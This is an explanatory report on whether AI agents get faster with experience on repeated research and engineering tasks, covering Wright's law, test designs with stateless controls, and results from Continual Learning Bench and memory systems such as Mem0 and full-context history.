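# Learning curves of AI agents on repeated research and engineering tasks

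## What a learning curve is, and what it would mean for an AI agent

A learning curve shows how cost, time or success rate changes as the same worker or factory does more jobs of one kind. Psychologists have drawn these curves for people practising a skill since around the start of the twentieth century, and engineers have drawn them for aircraft plants since the 1920s. The worker can also be an AI agent, which is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a terminal, until a task is done.

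Suppose a company gives an agent one bug after another in the same codebase, and the agent is now on its fiftieth. If the company wipes everything between bugs, the agent lists the directories, reads the README, works out how to run the tests, and tries a fix that already broke the build on bug thirty-one before it eventually finds a repair, much as it did on bug one. If the agent instead starts with notes from the first forty-nine bugs, it opens the right module straight away and avoids the bad fix. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, draws nearly the same contrast with an imagined debugging assistant and calls the difference "a qualitative change". Both examples are hypothetical, and only measurement can show whether the second agent is faster, and by how much, because notes take time to read and some will be out of date.

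### Wright's law

The usual yardstick comes from aircraft. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, dates the first reported observation of the pattern in manufacturing to 1925. The classic statement came in 1936, when T. P. Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. On logarithmic paper the points fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to

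C(n) = C(1) · n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) the cost of the nth, and b a number that sets how steeply costs fall. Going from n units to 2n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever n is. That fraction is the progress ratio. With a progress ratio of 80%, b is about 0.32 and every doubling takes off a fifth. A job that took 100 hours the first time takes 80 the second time, 64 the fourth and 51 the eighth. After six doublings, at the sixty-fourth, it takes 26, since 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26. Two-thirds of that saving has arrived by the eighth repetition.

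The figure of 80% comes from the airframe industry. In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos describes Wright's result as labour hours per aircraft falling in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number built, so each doubling reduces them to about 79% of their previous level (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79). The slope varies between operations, and it was steeper at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, whose records Mishina used in *Learning by New Experiences*. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 direct labour hours each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. The classical curve fitted to these data falls 27.9% per doubling, a progress ratio of about 72%.

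Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports a 1952 study by W. Z. Hirsch in which the curve averaged 87.1% for machining and 75.4% for assembly, where more of the work is manual. Colasuonno also warns that the formula has two versions. Wright applied it to the average cost of all the units built so far, while J. R. Crawford, working from wartime data, applied it to the cost of each unit separately. C(n) above is Crawford's version. The two versions give different results even in a short run. On an 80% curve, the second unit costs 80% as much as the first under Crawford's version but 60% as much under Wright's, because the two units together must average 80% of the first unit's cost.

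The law describes a pattern but doesn't explain its cause. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Wright's own list of causes, which Mishina quotes, includes workers becoming more proficient, but also fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and tooling good enough that less skilled people could do the work. Colasuonno prefers the name "progress curve" for this reason. Mishina adds that a plant that builds more aircraft in total usually also builds them at a faster rate, so statistics alone can hardly separate learning from economies of scale. It will also be hard to identify the cause of an AI agent's curve, since the agent may fix its fiftieth bug quickly because it gained something from the earlier forty-nine or because that bug was easy.

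Aircraft plants built much of what they learned from experience into the tooling Wright mentioned, such as jigs and fixtures, so a new worker could benefit from it on the first day. An agent whose model never changes could also improve by accumulating better tools.

### Practice in economics and psychology

Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into growth theory in 1962. Economists had been treating technical progress as a function of time, and Arrow wanted to explain it by experience. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year for fifteen years with no new investment. Yet Arrow also concluded from the psychology of learning, as Geanakoplos recounts, that people learn from experience by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. The two ideas conflict somewhat, and the same conflict will arise with agents. An agent will probably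 learn little from fifty copies of one bug after the first few. It will learn more from fifty different bugs, but less of what it learns will apply to the next one.

The power law of practice has the same form as Wright's law but describes individual people. It is T = B·N^(−a), where T is the time a task takes on the Nth trial and B is the time it took on the first. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed a mechanism for it and built a computer model. In their task, the subject has a row of ten lights and ten buttons, and presses the buttons that match whichever lights come on. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and the human data include more than 75,000 trials.

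At first the model handles lights one at a time. After handling two patterns in a row within a trial, it can store the pair as a single "chunk" and process it in one step from then on. The first chunks soon save steps because small patterns come up often. Later chunks cover larger patterns, which seldom recur, so they save less and less. A simulation of 72,633 trials, using a faster approximation of the model, produced a power-law curve like the human one.

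Rosenbloom and Newell also complained that AI research had mostly studied how systems acquire a correct method, and that these systems stopped learning once they had one. People, by contrast, keep getting faster long after they can do a task without mistakes.

### Why an agent stays where it is by default

Most of today's agents are in the position that Rosenbloom and Newell complained of, for a simple reason. What a language model does depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set, and on the text in front of it. Developers normally freeze the weights at release. Around the model sits the harness, the software that runs its tools and decides what it sees at each step. Du writes the combination as

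a = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

Here a is the agent's next action, θ the weights, x the current input and g the goal. M is whatever memory exists, and R(M, x) is the part of it that the harness retrieves. A second equation updates M after every step, but none updates θ. If the harness empties M when a task ends, the agent applies the same function to the fiftieth bug as to the first. Individual runs will still differ because models pick their words partly at random, but they won't tend to get better or worse over successive tasks.

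So any improvement has to enter through M, x or θ. Several channels could carry it:

- Context is the text that the model has in front of it at the moment. If the harness leaves earlier bugs there, the model can draw on them until the space runs out.
- Written memory consists of notes or records that the agent saves and reads again on later tasks.
- A skill library stores procedures, scripts or tools that the agent wrote and can reuse.
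- Accumulated code is what earlier work left in the codebase itself, such as tests and helper functions. It arrives through x, so it can help an agent that has no notes at all.
- Weight updates train the model further on its own experience and so change θ. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, contrast this kind of storage, which they call parametric, with textual memory that a person can open and edit.

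Each of these adds to the cost of a run. Yang and colleagues approximate that cost as the cost of the tokens the agent generates (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), plus the costs of using tools, using memory and retrying after failures. Experience can reduce the token and retry costs, since an agent that already has the test command doesn't have to search for it, but it increases the memory cost. If an agent spends more on reading its notes than the notes save in searching, its runs become more expensive with experience, even if every note is correct.

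### Improvements that look like learning

Within-deployment learning is an agent's improvement while in use, without the release of a new model. In a company's logs, it can be hard to distinguish from other causes of improvement.

The most obvious of these is a newer model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the software tasks the company's best model could complete about half the time grew from roughly five hours of human work to roughly twelve. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, a team that switched models halfway through its fifty bugs might well have seen its repair times drop, and experience with the earlier bugs would not have caused the drop.

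More thinking time can also raise an agent's chance of fixing a single hard bug. If the harness then discards the reasoning, the agent starts the next bug with the same ability as before and needs just as much thinking time.

Repeated tries at one task can be mistaken for learning because they also produce a rising curve. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, that chance is 88% after six tries. The agent is no better on the sixth try than on the first, and it starts the next task at 30% again.

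Extra tries also have a limit that experience might not have. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again does not help with the kind of task the agent always fails, but a note from a related task might.

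### Learning inside a task and across tasks

An agent can gather a lot of experience and still show no learning curve if all of that experience comes from one task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that completes eight hours' worth of such work must be using what it found early on. This learning within a task is held mostly in the context, and by default the harness discards it when the task ends.

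Learning across tasks means that work on one bug makes a different bug easier to fix. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, it might keep excellent track of a single long investigation but write notes that are useless to anyone starting the next one.

METR makes a related distinction when it explains what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. This works for agents that retain nothing between problems, because splitting up the work doesn't increase the total hours. If a worker learns from each problem, splitting up the work does increase them. Suppose that the first bug takes an hour to fix and the worker is on an 80% curve. The fiftieth bug then takes about 17 minutes, and all fifty take about 20 hours. Fifty new workers with one bug each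 would finish within an hour, but would put in 50 hours of work in total.

### One-shot evaluations and the time horizon

Capability tests are usually one-shot evaluations, in which each attempt at a task starts with no experience of earlier tasks or attempts. The term refers to this blank start, so it still applies when the agent takes hundreds of steps or the evaluators repeat the run. In METR's procedure, for example, each task gets six independent runs, about 1,000 runs in all, and in each run the agent works through many steps in the task's environment, up to a limit on time and tokens.

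The best-known number from such tests is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length t. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. In terms of the logarithm of t, such a curve has the form

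P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours of running time.

The human times come from people who are also new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the project for years. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and climbs steadily after that.

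Forecasters rely heavily on this number and extrapolate its growth. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By Cotra's account, the horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that pace implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

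Forecasters most want to predict when AI R&D will be automated, meaning that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Members of the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic as the largest single reason. An automated researcher would run thousands of related experiments on the same code, and a one-shot score describes only the first of them. The sixty-fourth experiment would cost about a quarter as much as the first on an 80% curve, even with no new model released in between. If the curve were flat, it would cost the same as the first, while the human new hires in the comparison kept getting faster.

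## Setting up a test that isolates learning

To measure an agent's learning curve, a tester gives it a series of tasks and tracks how its results change. The hard part is ensuring that only the agent's experience differs between the first task and the fiftieth.

### What repeats

The narrowest choice is to repeat the same task instance, such as fixing one bug in one version of the code. An agent that saved its patch can apply it again, so this mostly tests recall.

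At the other extreme, only the type of task repeats. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), every task is a machine-learning research problem in which the agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, generates several solutions and picks one within a fixed budget. The paper tests whether experience changes where the agent starts, how it searches or how good its final solution is.

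The fifty bugs in the previous section fall between the two, since the bugs differ but the codebase stays the same. An agent can reuse what it learned about the directories and test commands, but it still has to work out each fix.

A tester could also keep the customer fixed and see whether the agent learns that person's preferences. This is hard to do cheaply. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) lists this test as future work and doubts that current models can imitate users well enough for it.

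A result for one of these choices doesn't apply to the others. For example, an agent that gets much faster in one codebase may start out no faster in the next.

### What counts as faster

A tester can measure wall-clock time, tokens, dollar cost, steps (single actions such as running a command), the time people spend reviewing the result, or the success rate at a fixed budget. Wall-clock time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are, and dollar cost changes with prices. Human review time may matter most to a company, since a patch the agent wrote in four minutes can take an engineer an hour to check, but measuring it means paying engineers.

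An agent can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Suppose it needs 20 steps to fix its first bug and reads 10,000 tokens at each step, or 200,000 in all. By the fiftieth bug it needs only 10 steps, but the harness now adds records of the earlier bugs to its input at every step, so it reads 40,000 tokens per step and 400,000 in all, twice as many as for the first bug.

A single score can also mix speed with success. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, score each bug fix as

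r = 1 − (steps − 1)/40

if the patch works, and as 0 if it doesn't. Take two agents with ten bugs each. One fixes six of them in 5 steps apiece and scores 5.4. The other fixes eight in 15 steps apiece and scores 5.2. Most software teams would probably prefer the second agent. The formula also can't show whether a rising score comes from quicker fixes or from more of them, so a tester should report the two separately as well.

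### Running the agent twice

A change in an agent's score may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than learning. The score can rise because later tasks are easier. *ContinualSkillBench* covers five domains with 100 linked subtasks each, in order of increasing difficulty, so an agent that learned steadily could still do worse at the end than at the start.

The standard control is a stateless twin: the same agent on the same tasks, with everything from earlier tasks erased. The tester first runs the series with the agent's state intact, then runs it again with a reset before every task. The gain on task t is

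g_t = r_t(stateful) − r_t(stateless)

To isolate learning, compare an agent's score on a bug after it has worked on earlier bugs with its score on the same bug without that experience. A hard bug lowers both scores and a strong model raises both, so the difference between them reflects learning rather than difficulty or raw ability. On the fifth bug, the difference shows how much working on the first four helped.

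Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks with different scales. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement that the stateless agent had left:

normalised gain = (r̄(stateful) − r̄(stateless)) / (r_max − r̄(stateless))

Here r̄ is the average score over the series and r_max is the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.45 with its experience and 0.30 without it, and the maximum is 0.90, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The measure comes from education research, where Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of physics students.

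The denominator favours agents that start strong. An agent that goes from 0.60 to 0.75 has the same raw gain of 0.15 but a normalised gain of 50%. Readers need both underlying scores to tell whether an agent started strong.

How an agent can improve also depends on what the tester erases between tasks, which varies between series in Continual Learning Bench. In the bug-fixing series, each bug starts in a fresh container, so the agent can't reuse scripts left over from earlier bugs. In the sales-forecasting series, the stateful agent keeps its workspace and can reuse code and even trained models.

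Memory also adds text to the model's context, which could change its behaviour whatever the text contains. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for coding agents, controls for this by replacing the stored records in its memory-off condition while keeping the same context budget. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites *VibeMemBench*'s finding that 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system did no better than the memory-off condition.

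### Order, noise and drift

The order of the tasks can matter as much as the memory. *LifeMem* (2026) compares a series that groups similar tasks together with a random shuffle of the same kind of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the same memory system scored 44.13 on the grouped series and 39.63 on the shuffled one. With a DeepSeek model, the gap was 3.7 points. A tester who tries only one order can't tell how much of the gain comes from that order. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues shuffle tasks within each stage of a series where the design allows it.

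As a related control, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares a memory built from all past attempts at once with one built in batches, as an agent in use would have to build it. The two conditions differ only in how the attempts are added to memory, so a gap in their results points to the updating process as the cause.

Luck can also make stateful and stateless runs differ. If an agent has a 50% chance of fixing each of 19 bugs, the number it fixes has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the difference between one stateful and one stateless run has a standard deviation of about 3.1. A gain of three bugs from a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence of learning. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.4. Averaging five stateful runs but using one stateless run reduces it only to 2.4, because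 the baseline is still a single noisy run. Real bugs vary in difficulty, and those that an agent always or never fixes add no noise, so these figures are upper limits for independent attempts.

An A/A comparison can measure how noisy a test is by comparing the agent without memory with itself, so any difference must be due to chance. *One Run Is Not Enough* includes this step in a study of a small coding agent built on Gemma 4. When the harness shortened a long conversation, it reminded the agent of its last finding, but the reminder made no measurable difference.

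How a tester chooses tasks can also create an apparent gain. Suppose a tester collects 40 bugs that an agent failed to fix, gives the agent a memory and tries again. If the agent had a 50% chance of fixing each bug on any attempt, it would fix about 20 on the second attempt even without the memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) avoids this by taking its no-memory scores from three runs separate from those it used to sort the tasks. It also keeps the model, harness version and time limits the same in every condition.

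The last control is drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier experience wrong. Without it, an agent that blindly copies its old notes can look as good as one that checks them. Introducing the change halfway through lets the tester see how far the gain falls and how quickly it recovers.

### Continual Learning Bench

Continual Learning Bench is the fullest attempt to combine these controls. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the company Snorkel AI released it in 2026, with 301 tasks in six series. The similarly named CL-bench is a separate test that measures how well models learn from material in the prompt.

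| Series | Tasks | What there is to learn | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Layout, test commands and conventions of two Python repositories | Steps saved on bugs the agent fixes |
| Database Exploration | 40 | Table structure and data formats | Queries saved on correct answers |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true channels |
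| Cohort Studies | 20 | What drives survival in an invented disease | Information added to a naive estimate |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth rates at three furniture stores | Forecast accuracy |

A series of tasks has to meet three criteria. There must be headroom, so that any agent starts well below the maximum and can't close the gap with what its model learned in training. The tasks must share hidden structure that an agent can discover and use. And earlier tasks must provide information that helps with later ones, such as error messages or failed tests. After two of the authors had checked a series, two or three experts in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether experience should help. Each expert spent about two hours on a round of review.

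Two of the series meet these criteria less well than the rest. One uses bugs from tablib and tenacity, public repositories that the models may well have seen in training, so even a stateless agent may already know some of the code. In the other, Cohort Studies, the agent never sees its score and has to notice by itself how each study is relevant to the others.

Database Exploration shows the design most clearly. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, which are stored in ten tables with unhelpful names. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries. An agent that has learned that g2_reviews holds the electronics reviews and that the column vrf marks verified purchases can count those purchases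 with one query. A stateless agent would need two or three more queries to rediscover the names.

After question 20, the tester migrates the database. The tester adds a new price column with updated prices to Electronics and leaves the old column in place. The tester also adds the suffix "_legacy" to the name of a product attributes table, removes some of its rows, and creates a new table to replace it. An old query may therefore still run but return a wrong answer. As Asawa explains in a talk in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the agent is told about the migration and then has to work out which of its beliefs still hold.

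Other series only appear to drift. For example, the radio transmitters stay the same throughout, but more of them become active over time. An agent that discards its old map whenever its observations change will lose points in that series, although the same habit might help it after the database migration.

### What the benchmark found

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a model and a method of keeping experience. The simplest method, full context, keeps the whole history in the model's context window for as long as it fits. Notepad lets the model keep its own notes. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems, and Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding harnesses that shorten long conversations automatically. The reward column compares every system with the same reference, GPT-5.4 with no memory. The gain column compares each system with a stateless version of itself.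 The ranges are 95% intervals, and the cost is for one run through all six series.

| Method | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
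| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
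| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Full context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on both measures, with a gain of 25.4%. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues conclude that plain full context beats dedicated memory. The results support this for ACE, which cost twice as much as full context with Sonnet 4.6 and gained a third as much, but not clearly for Mem0, which gained almost exactly as much as full context at the same cost when both used GPT-5.4.

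Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Asawa, makes the stronger claim that a memory system cost eight times as much for a third of the gain. In the published table, those two ratios come from different comparisons. ACE cost eight times as much as full context with Gemini 3 Flash and gained about half as much. It gained a third as much as the more expensive Sonnet system.

To reach the maximum gain on the codebase series, an agent would have to fix every bug in one step. On the database series, it would have to answer every question without a query, including the first, when it knows nothing about the tables. The best agent's gain of 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that it missed three-quarters of what it could have learned. Nobody has published human scores for comparison, though Snorkel AI is working on some.

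Results vary widely around the average from one series to another. On Blind Spectrum Monitoring, every system scored about 19.8 out of 90 without memory, because a stateless agent can report only the signals it sees in the current scan. Full context with GPT-5.4 raised that score to 46.2, while ACE did not change it. In the poker series, Sonnet won 317 big blinds over 120 hands with no memory and only 115 with a notepad. In Database Exploration, much of the winning system's gain arose because its stateless twin often scored zero. The stateful agent avoided those failures, which is different from the steady speeding-up that a classical learning curve describes.

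Cohort Studies shows why gain alone is not enough to judge a system. Of the twelve systems in it, the Sonnet notepad system had the highest gain but also the lowest score. Memory improved its performance from very poor to poor.

The codebase series is the closest to the subject of this report, and its results are modest. The overall winner scored about 7.1 points out of 19 without experience and about 9.8 with it. Mem0 had the largest gain, at 3.0 points, and four of the twelve systems did worse with their experience than without it. These figures are also uncertain, because Asawa, Glaze and colleagues ran nearly every stateful system five times but each stateless baseline only once. They reasoned that order can't affect an agent with no memory, but such an agent's score still varies by chance from run to run. The error margins they report for the gain on each series are the same as those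 for the stateful score, so they leave out noise in the baseline. Without memory, the five systems built on GPT-5.4 scored from 8.1 to 10.0. Differences between the harnesses may explain part of that spread, but it's larger than all but two of the twelve gains.

### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Two agents can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly but forget what it learned earlier, while the other remembers more but adapts slowly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues therefore split normalised gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task of each new stage, such as the first question after the migration or the first hand against a new opponent, when the agent has only experience from earlier stages to use. Plasticity is the gain on the remaining tasks of the stage. The total gain is the average of the two, weighted by the fraction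 of tasks in each group.

The Sonnet notepad system was the most stable. Full context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity, and ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. These results need care because only two of the 40 database questions open a stage, and one of those is the first question, when the agent has no experience to keep. The formula gives stability little weight in such a series, however well the agent remembers.

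The transcripts show both kinds of failure. In Sales Prediction, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years, as if it had forgotten the first correction. In Cohort Studies, another agent reached the fifteenth study with useful evidence from earlier ones, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted identical estimates for all of them.

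Asawa, Glaze and colleagues list several limits of their work. The six domains don't cover all real work, and each series has between 12 and 120 tasks, fewer than an agent might face in long use. The first evaluation didn't include small models or methods that update a model's weights. The short series may also make full context look better than it would in longer use, because that method can't choose what to keep once the history outgrows the context window.

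The models are also dated. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same twelve systems, though the company's pages for other benchmarks already included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The leaderboard's recalculated scores differ from the paper's. Full context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, now tie for the highest gain at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 is now ahead of full context, 22.4% to 18.9%.

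Newer models may learn better. In the interview, Asawa says that Anthropic ran the benchmark when it released Claude Fable, and that a system built on Fable beat ones built on Opus or Sonnet, but gives no scores. Separately, Anthropic reported that saved notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire. That figure is a ratio of two gains, and normalising those gains would require each model's score without notes.

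There is also some evidence that dedicated memory matters less as models improve. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared Mem0 with full context on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, and Mem0 outperformed full context only with GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three. But the paper tested recall from one long conversation, which is very different from fixing fifty bugs.

### Why a plain list of tasks isn't enough

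Asawa argues against having an agent work through an existing benchmark in order, even though this would take much less work than building a new test, because the problems in ordinary benchmarks have little to do with each other. Solving the first problem of a mathematics contest doesn't make the second much easier, so a flat curve wouldn't show whether the agent can learn.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this objection directly in *AGENTCL*. Their framework, from Ohio State University, builds two kinds of task series for coding, online research and language reasoning. In a compositional series, earlier tasks contain partial solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks need. In a naive series, there is no guarantee that earlier tasks help with later ones. The researchers ran different memory designs on both kinds.

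The designs differed little on the naive series, but the compositional series showed much more clearly which ones picked up useful experience. A team that tested its memory system only on a naive series might conclude that the design makes no difference, when the tasks gave it little to remember. Naive series can still reveal memories that do harm. Shu and colleagues found small gains and sometimes losses, both on these series and on held-out tasks outside them.

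Shu and colleagues also sent agents through the same tasks a second time. According to a summary of their results, the best coding accuracy was 66.7% on the first pass and 64.6% on the second. The two figures may come from different memory designs, but they suggest that even exact repetition doesn't guarantee improvement.

Continual Learning Bench and the compositional series in AGENTCL are both designed so that there is something to learn. They may therefore overstate how much an agent would gain from a company's ordinary queue of work, where the next bug may be unrelated to the last. To estimate that gain, a tester would need to run the agent on the actual queue in its actual order and compare it with an identical agent that keeps no memory between tasks.

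### Ways a test can show false learning

- The later tasks are easier. A stateless twin on the same tasks will speed up as well.
- Someone updates the model or the harness partway through. Both runs need the same fixed versions from start to finish.
- The agent gives up sooner. Its average number of steps falls, but so does the number of bugs it fixes.
- The test repeats exact instances, and the agent has stored the answers. New bugs in the same codebase will show whether it learned anything more general.
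- The stateful agent gets more tokens, more time or more attempts. An equal budget for both runs removes that advantage.
- The reset breaks something, for example by deleting a file that the agent needs. The twin then does badly for reasons unrelated to memory. A brand-new copy of the agent should score about the same as the twin.
- The tester chose tasks that the agent had failed before. Some would succeed on a second try anyway, so the baseline has to come from fresh runs.
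- Weak runs drop out. In the main setting of the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so an average over the runs that reach level eight leaves out every run that failed earlier.
- The gain comes from one lucky order or one lucky run. Several runs of both the agent and its twin, with the order shuffled, will show how much the result moves by chance.
- The tester tries several measures and reports the one that improved. Choosing the measure before the first run prevents this.

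## Carrying experience in context and written memory

In Continual Learning Bench, agents that kept their whole history in context mostly did better than agents with dedicated memory systems. But the task series were short, and the history grows with every task. Alternatives to keeping the whole history differ in what the agent saves, when it saves it, how it retrieves it, and how much they add to the cost of a task.

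### Keeping the full history

With full context, the agent doesn't have to write or search for anything, because the model reads the whole record of earlier bugs at every step.

Keeping past work in context uses many tokens because the agent rereads it at every step. Suppose each finished bug leaves a record of 10,000 tokens. By the fiftieth bug, the history holds 490,000 tokens, and an agent that takes 20 steps reads 9.8 million tokens of history, compared with perhaps 200,000 for the new bug's own material.

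Caching makes this cheaper because providers can save the model's processing of text that hasn't changed since the last call, and they charge less for it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) measured the savings on GPT-5.1 with long, stable prompts. The cache supplied 91.8% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%, so a cached token cost about a tenth of the normal price. At that rate the old history would still cost as much as a million fresh tokens, about five times the cost of the bug's own material.

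A long history can also be hard to use. Du cites evidence that models recall information from the middle of a long context less reliably than information near the beginning or end.

### Compaction and notepads

Compaction shortens the history, usually when it gets close to the limit of the context window. The harness can drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary, or keep only the details that seem relevant to the current task. What remains stays in the context, so the agent still doesn't need to search for it. The agent has less to read on each task, but every summary takes an extra model call.

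Each round of summarising also loses details. Du calls this "summarization drift" and gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its first instructions have been summarised at least three times, and a rare but critical one, such as never to call the production database directly, may have disappeared.

Models can learn to compress better. *SWE-MeM* (2026) trains coding agents to manage their own memory, and its 30-billion-parameter model fixed 60.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects. But the agent learns to manage memory only within one long task and carries nothing over to the next.

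With a notepad, the model decides what to keep. In the version Asawa and colleagues tested, the model updates its notes at every step, and the harness inserts them at the start of the next one. Writing the notes uses tokens even when the agent has learned nothing new. Because the notes come near the start of the prompt, changing them also prevents the cache from being reused for everything after them.

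In Continual Learning Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither a notepad nor Claude Code's compaction was cheaper than full context. With GPT-5.4, the notepad cost about a fifth less than full context, but produced less than half the gain.

Letting a model rewrite all its notes at once can reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues observed this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model keeps and updates a set of strategies and code snippets. At one step the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had reached without notes.

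### Retrieved facts, playbooks and distilled lessons

Mem0 keeps short facts in a database outside the context. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, the ten messages before them, and a summary of the conversation, then extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar memories. The model then adds the fact, merges it into an old memory, deletes a memory that the fact contradicts, or changes nothing. The system later finds memories by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and adds the nearest matches to the context.

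*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) tests a written-memory system of the same name with questions about ten long conversations. With the full conversation in context, the model scored 72.9% and read about 26,000 tokens per question. With Mem0, it scored 66.9% and read 1,764. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with full context and at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0. The token count for Mem0 excludes the tokens used to write its memories, and the test measures only recall of conversations.

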